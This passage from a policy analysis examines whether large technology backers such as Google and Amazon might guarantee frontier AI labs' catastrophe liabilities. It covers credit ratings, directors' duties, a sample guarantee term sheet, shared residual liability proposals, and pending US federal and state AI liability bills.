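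A technology company guaranteeing one lab would be far less exposed than the bond insurers were, because guarantees were their whole business, while Alphabet could pay a claim from advertising income. General Electric is a closer comparison because it had large industrial businesses as well as a finance arm. The finance arm borrowed cheaply on the strength of its parent's credit rating, and Semafor notes that this nearly brought the parent down in 2008. General Electric needed an emergency investment from Warren Buffett and a federal guarantee of its finance arm's new debt.

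These cases are a reason to keep the guarantee small relative to the guarantor and to take into account what the guarantor has already promised the same industry. In the Google example, the $100 billion guarantee raises the possible loss by about half, from $195 billion to $295 billion. A $10 billion guarantee would raise it by about 5 per cent.

### Credit ratings and directors' duties

Rating agencies may treat a guarantee as debt if they think someone is likely to call on it. Alphabet had $98 billion of long-term debt in June, so a $100 billion guarantee could roughly double that debt in an agency's calculations. If a downgrade raised Alphabet's interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, the direct cost would eventually be $0.2 billion a year on $200 billion of borrowing. That is much less than the $1 billion expected cost of a $100 billion guarantee with a 1 per cent chance of a call.

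The terms that protect a beneficiary can make a downgrade more dangerous for the guarantor. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, and many of its contracts required it to hand over more collateral if its rating fell. Agencies downgraded it in September 2008, and the Federal Reserve had to lend it $85 billion the next day. A regulator would sensibly want an AI guarantor to put up cash if its credit weakened, as offshore rules require a company to find other security, but the guarantor would then have to raise the cash when it was scarce.

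A backer's directors owe their duties to the backer and its shareholders, and have no duty to protect the public from another company's product. If Amazon gave Anthropic an unlimited guarantee without charge, Amazon's shareholders could object that it gave away their money. A paid and capped guarantee would be much easier to justify. American courts rarely second-guess directors who were properly informed, had no personal interest in the deal and could give a rational business reason for it. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's mortgage losses, because failing to foresee a business risk does not by itself make directors liable.

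Directors may refuse because they think their legal duties are stricter than they are. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that boards wrongly believe they must maximise shareholder value, and so drop social commitments the law allows. Directors who approved a guarantee would also have to keep monitoring the risk, because shareholders can sue a board that makes no real attempt to monitor a danger central to the business.

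### What a guarantee or a refusal tells investors

Investors could interpret a guarantee in opposite ways. A backer that has read a lab's safety tests and still accepts $50 billion of the risk seems to think an accident is unlikely. But shareholders who had never thought about such an accident might start to worry when they saw the guarantee in the company's accounts. Other labs that the backer holds shares in might also ask for the same terms.

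A refusal could be more damaging. If Amazon publicly turned down a $20 billion guarantee for Anthropic, customers and insurers might conclude that it knew of something alarming, even if it objected only to the price. This may be one reason for backers to avoid the subject. If the law required a guarantee for every large lab, giving one would signal less because it would no longer be voluntary. The fee could still reveal what the backer thought of the risk.

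### Reasons to accept

Guaranteeing a lab's debts lowers its borrowing costs, as Broadcom's cover for Anthropic's chip purchases did. A safety guarantee pays victims instead of lenders, so its effect on interest rates depends on what right the backer has to be repaid by the lab. Suppose a lab has $100 billion and owes $50 billion to lenders and $150 billion to accident victims, all with equal rights to payment. Each gets half of what they are owed, so the lenders lose $25 billion. If a backer pays the victims $100 billion and then claims that sum from the lab on equal terms, the lab still owes $200 billion and the lenders are no better off. If the backer agrees to wait until everyone else has been paid, the lab owes the others only $100 billion, and the lenders are repaid in full.

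With a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year, the backer's promise to wait saves the lenders an average of $0.25 billion a year but costs the backer $1 billion, because nothing is left to repay the backer. Cheaper loans alone would therefore not pay for the guarantee. Hospitals, banks and governments might also buy more from a lab that could compensate them, but there is no evidence yet of how much more.

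The value of goodwill is even harder to estimate. Backers need permits for data centres and power plants, and they want government contracts. They also face antitrust cases, though a judge would have no reason to give Alphabet credit for guaranteeing Anthropic. Goodwill is more likely to influence legislators considering something harsher. Under California's pre-1931 rule of proportional liability, Google would owe about $40 billion of a $300 billion shortfall at Anthropic. A $20 billion guarantee would be a good bargain if it persuaded legislators not to revive that rule. But they might instead treat the voluntary guarantee as a minimum and ask for more.

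A backer's strongest reason to give a guarantee is probably to protect its stake. Suppose that without one, a regulator might keep Anthropic's best models off the market, and that this would cut the value of Google's shares in Anthropic by a fifth, or about $29 billion. Google could justify spending $1 billion a year on a guarantee if it thought the chance of such an order was above about 3.4 per cent a year. If Anthropic paid a fee, an even smaller chance would be enough.

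A backer may refuse because it can usually protect its stake by waiting. After an accident, it can look at the damage and rescue the lab only if what remains is worth more than the rescue would cost, whereas a guarantor has to pay even if the lab is worthless. A backer will therefore want something in return for committing in advance, as Google did when it backed Anthropic's Texas leases.

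## What kind of guarantee might be accepted or imposed?

A backer that wants to protect its stake might sign a guarantee if the terms addressed its main objections. No single design addresses all of them, and the designs backers would accept most readily do the least for victims.

### Designs a backer might sign

A cap, like the one that protects the parent companies of weak American banks, limits how much a backer can lose if the guarantee is mispriced. But it gives the backer no more control over the lab, and after a very large accident most victims would still go unpaid.

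If investors divide a guarantee in proportion to their stakes, none of them pays to protect the others, but victims' protection depends on whether the investors divide the shortfall or a fixed sum. If Amazon and Google, which together hold 28 per cent of Anthropic, each promised to cover a share of any shortfall equal to its stake, a $300 billion shortfall would cost them $84 billion between them and leave victims $216 billion short. If they divided a fixed sum instead, victims would know in advance how much cover they had. Either way, the holders of the other 72 per cent would contribute only if the lab paid a fee for the guarantee.

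Backers have the least reason to refuse a guarantee that covers only defined tasks. The 90-day wind-down and year of guarding model weights described earlier would cost about $200 million, or half a day's operating income for Alphabet. But this kind of guarantee would not compensate people the model had already harmed.

A backer could also add a safety clause to a contract it already has. For the Kentucky lease, which Google backs, the clause would have to bind Anthropic, for example by raising Anthropic's fee to Google while a safety test was overdue. Google could not cancel its backing whenever Anthropic broke a safety promise, because the landlord's lenders would lose their protection over something they cannot influence. Google would take on no new debt, which removes most of its objections, but it could waive the clause whenever enforcing it was bad for business. The Kentucky backing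 may last less than a year.

A fee would compensate the guarantor for its risk, and the right to inspect the lab would help it set the price. Insurers use the same tools, and researchers disagree about how well they would work on AI. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argued that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that push AI firms to reduce risk. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI replied that insurers could do more if policymakers got involved. A guarantor that also hosts the lab's models can see much more of what the lab does than an insurer can. But inspection makes a backer easier to sue if it ignores a bad test result.

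### A sample term sheet

The terms below combine a cap, a split by stake, a fee and limited inspection. The lab has $60 billion available to pay claims. Backer A owns 15 per cent of the lab and Backer B owns 10 per cent.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Debts covered | Court judgments, and settlements the trustee approves, for harm from one accident involving the lab's models |
| Cap | $30 billion, of which A owes up to $18 billion and B up to $12 billion; neither covers the other's share |
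| Who can claim | A professional trustee acting for victims, 30 days after the lab fails to pay or as soon as it files for bankruptcy |
| Safety promises | A dated list of tests and safeguards, which the lab signs |
| Inspection | An independent evaluator tells the backers only whether the lab has passed; they have no veto over releases |
| Fee | $1.2 billion a year while the lab passes, $2.1 billion a year while it fails |
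| Recourse | The backers can recover money from the lab only after its other creditors |
| Duration | Five years without a right to cancel, covering accidents in that period whenever victims claim; selling shares does not end it |
| Changes | Only with the trustee's written consent |

The lower fee is 4 per cent of the cap, the rate the previous section gave for a 1 per cent yearly chance of a call.

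Suppose the evaluator finds on 1 March that the lab's monitoring system no longer catches staged attacks. The fee rises from $100 million to $175 million a month. If the lab repairs the system by 1 May, the lapse costs it an extra $150 million. The trustee has no claim, because nobody has been hurt.

Now suppose the lab leaves the system broken, and in June criminals use its model to disable payment systems. Judgments and settlements come to $100 billion. The lab pays $60 billion and goes bankrupt, and the trustee claims the remaining $40 billion from the backers. A pays $18 billion and B pays $12 billion, so victims recover $90 billion. If B were insolvent too, they would recover $78 billion. The trustee does not have to prove that the lab broke its safety promise, because the backers guaranteed the damages whatever the cause. In a $500 billion accident, victims would still recover only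 $90 billion.

The fee also affects how careful the lab is. In the earlier worked example, the lab skipped a $1 billion precaution because it saved only $0.36 billion a year. If the lab could not pass without the precaution, taking it would also save $0.9 billion in fees, which would make it worth buying. But the precaution would cut the backers' own expected loss by only $0.18 billion a year (0.6 per cent of $30 billion). The other $0.72 billion of the fee difference is a penalty, which a lab would probably refuse to pay unless a regulator or an important customer insisted. A low cap therefore makes the guarantee easier to price but gives backers little reason to charge a careful lab less.

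Backers would still face losses that occur at the same time, and some risk of being sued for their own conduct. A notice that the lab has failed its test would give a backer some knowledge of the failure, and a claimant could ask why the backer kept supplying computers after that.

### A guarantee as a condition of release

Offshore regulators can demand a guarantee or other security because companies need their permission to drill. American senators have discussed a law that could give the government similar power over the release of AI models. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that negotiators also wanted to impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring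 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Congress could require developers to include a guarantee with that evidence.

This design overcomes a backer's preference for waiting, because the lab could not sell its best model until someone signed a guarantee. It does not help anyone price the risk, and once the lab had a large business, blocking its models would also hurt customers.

### Making affiliates answerable by statute

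A legislature could also make a lab's owners liable without asking them to sign anything. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would make developers liable, without proof of fault, for disasters such as those that cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Its definition of a developer includes any company that controls the lab, or shares a controller with it, through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models, but exempts passive investors and lenders.

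Google would be liable for DeepMind's models because it trains and releases them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, might avoid liability by leaving daily decisions to Google. The definition would not cover Amazon for Anthropic's models. Cloud suppliers are exempt only if they do not "direct or materially shape" a model's design, evaluation or release. A supplier that insisted on safety conditions could therefore lose its exemption and become liable for the whole loss, which would give backers a reason to refuse rights that might let them prevent an accident.

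The bill also voids any contract that requires an outsider to indemnify a developer for these losses. A guarantee given to a victims' trustee would probably survive, because the backer makes that promise to the victims. But the clause might void an arrangement like Johnson & Johnson's, in which the parent promised money to the subsidiary itself. Read literally, it could even void a developer's liability insurance.

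The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), has the same exemption for passive investors but would also make distributors liable for a defective model if their own conduct helped cause the harm. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models through their online marketplaces, so the bill could make them liable as sellers even though it exempts them as investors. Neither model bill would require anyone to set money aside.

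### Shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed that when an AI developer fails, its rivals should cover the liabilities it cannot pay. Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the idea from state insurance guaranty funds. When an American insurer becomes insolvent, a state association pays its customers' claims up to a limit and charges the other insurers in the state. Those insurers must pay even if they never invested in the failed company or agreed to support it.

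If a court held an AI developer liable for a catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay, every other frontier developer would pay part of the excess, in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue, much as the FDIC uses formulas to set what banks pay for deposit insurance. Suppose a lab fails and leaves victims $300 billion short, and the formula assigns the other four labs 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the industry's remaining risk. They would pay $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion respectively.

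Friedman mainly argues that rivals would watch each other. A lab that discovers a better way to control its models cannot easily profit from it, because others can copy the technique. A lab that might have to pay for the others' accidents would have a reason to share the technique for free. Friedman also expects labs to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to insure one another through mutual insurers, as many of the largest American law firms do.

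A lab might be less careful if its competitors would pay for its mistakes. Friedman would deal with this by making the failed lab exhaust its own money first, so that it would lose as much in an accident as it does now. But that might destroy a lab that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous company buy its staff and technology. Friedman therefore considers other triggers for the guarantee, such as a fixed sum or an official's decision. The lab could be made to repay its rivals over time. Friedman also points out that the public already bears the cost of careless labs, and that rivals would be better placed to object.

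Rivals may have little power to make a lab safer, however. If the lab must exhaust its own money before they pay, the scheme doesn't change its incentives, so any improvement has to come from pressure by competitors who cannot inspect its models or replace its managers. The FDIC can charge one bank for another's failure when both belong to the same group, where a single owner can control them all. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that labs can make safety agreements, but labs might also use it to agree to exclude newcomers or delay expensive products.

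The formula also has a weakness, because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a lab is. A lab would pay no less if it doubled its safety staff, and a small, careless lab would pay little.

The insurance model may also fail at this scale. Most states limit what they can charge insurers in a year, often to about 2 per cent of premiums. If a law limited AI developers' payments to 2 per cent of revenue, four labs with combined revenue of $200 billion would pay $4 billion a year and take 75 years to cover $300 billion. Without a limit, the labs would be billed just as customers and investors were deserting the whole industry, and if a smaller lab could not raise its $30 billion share, it would fail and the others would have to cover that share. Friedman accepts that the scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely held the first lab liable, its rivals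 would have little reason to fear having to pay.

One clear advantage of the proposal over a guarantee from investors is that it could cover Microsoft and Amazon whatever shares they held. Both develop their own models, so a law that defined frontier developers broadly enough would include them. Amazon could then owe money for an accident at OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it sold its Anthropic shares.

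Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposed spreading the loss differently, through compulsory private insurance for each developer, then an industry-run pool, then federal reinsurance. Taxpayers would carry some of the risk, but a catastrophe would be less likely to bankrupt one lab after another.

### How companies could avoid a compulsory guarantee

If a law applied only to affiliates, Alphabet could avoid it by putting a risky business into a new company and giving the shares to its own shareholders, since the two companies would no longer be affiliates. The new company might also fall below the revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and in the bill text published by the New York State Senate, because its former parent's revenue would no longer count. Legislators could copy the offshore rule and keep the former owner liable for anything that existed at the time of the transfer, in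 this case the models already trained.

A law that applied only to investors above a certain size would encourage them to reduce their stakes. If the threshold were 10 per cent, Google would have to sell about 3.5 per cent of Anthropic, worth roughly $52 billion at the offer price, to avoid liability. Its incentive to sell would depend on how much it might have to pay. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a $300 billion shortfall, liability for the whole amount would cost Google an expected $3 billion a year, while liability in proportion to its stake would cost $0.4 billion. A proportional rule with no threshold would therefore give investors much less reason to sell. The rule would also have to count loans that convert into shares, or Amazon could hold more of its investment as notes to reduce its liability.

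Strategic investors might also sell to pension funds and index funds, which run no data centres and have no leverage over the lab. The lab would keep its money and lose the investors best able to check on it. The new shareholders would still be proportionally liable in theory, but victims would have to pursue thousands of them. A legislature could avoid this by putting the duty on the company itself, as offshore regulators already do. The lab would then have to provide a guarantor, a surety bond or cash, whoever owned its shares.

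A developer would gain little by moving its headquarters abroad if the law applied to every model sold in the United States. Both model bills cover harm to a state's residents, wherever the developer is. Collecting from a foreign guarantor is harder, so a regulator could require the guarantor to hold assets in the United States, as nuclear regulators do. Developers that publish their model weights for anyone to download are the most difficult case. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would make them liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, but a foreign developer with no American assets or customers could ignore a judgment.

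### Would independent labs be shut out?

A compulsory guarantee of $10 billion would cost $400 million a year at the 4 per cent rate used above. That is about 1 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on chips, power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but 80 per cent of the revenue of a lab that earns $500 million a year. DeepMind and xAI could get the guarantee from their parents, perhaps without paying, which would give them an advantage over both Anthropic and the smaller lab.

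Insurers have offered far less cover than that, so an independent lab would probably have to ask a large technology company with competing models. That company could refuse, or demand shares and access that the lab would not otherwise give up. This would probably make more labs dependent on Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

A regulator could reduce the damage by basing the size of the guarantee on what a model can do. A lab whose model could not help with serious hacking or weapons would need little or no guarantee. A $500 million requirement would cost $20 million a year. The regulator could also accept cash, bonds or membership of an industry pool, or sell guarantees itself as a last resort. But a small lab with a very dangerous model could not pay for an accident, and the rule is meant to keep that lab out of the market until someone else guarantees payment. It is less clear whether the regulator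 can tell such a lab from a harmless one.

### Bills on security and liability

Nobody appears to have introduced a bill in 2025 or 2026 that would make AI developers provide financial security. The Trump administration prefers legal liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favour holding developers responsible under existing law, and that legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough. A policy that relies on damages needs financial security more than one that relies on inspections does, because of the judgment-proof problem.

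Several federal proposals would make developers easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against developers and deployers, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
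- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported in October.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

In July 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on testing and company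 liability.

Illinois has considered both extending and limiting liability. Senate Bill 3502, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), was introduced in February 2026 and would expand product liability claims against AI developers. Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer from liability for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report. Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm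 caused by criminals who directed a model to disable payment systems would probably fall outside that definition.

OpenAI supported Illinois Senate Bill 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists the bill's last action as a referral to the Senate's AI and social media committee on 18 February. The governor signed a different bill, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That law requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawmakers amended it to make clear that it creates no civil liability, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating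 powerful AI models advances*.

A liability shield like the one in Senate Bill 3444 would make a guarantee nearly worthless for the disasters the shield covers, because a guarantor owes no more than the lab does. The argument for a shield is that a developer cannot watch every customer, and one enormous award could destroy a careful company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a narrower shield. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies under government supervision, and in return would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse.

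Legislators could demand a guarantee in exchange for a limit on liability. Congress made a similar bargain with the nuclear industry in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, all operators contribute if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds its coverage, and their total liability is capped at about $16 billion. Allen recommended that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme of this kind for AI and introduce it in stages.

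A badly designed bargain could leave victims worse off than they are now. Suppose a lab with $100 billion causes a $400 billion accident. If the law required a $50 billion guarantee and limited all liability to that amount, victims would receive $50 billion instead of the $100 billion they could collect today. If the law limited only the backers' liability, victims could also claim the lab's own money and would receive $150 billion. The law would also prevent victims from suing backers for negligence to recover more than the limit, which a private contract cannot do.
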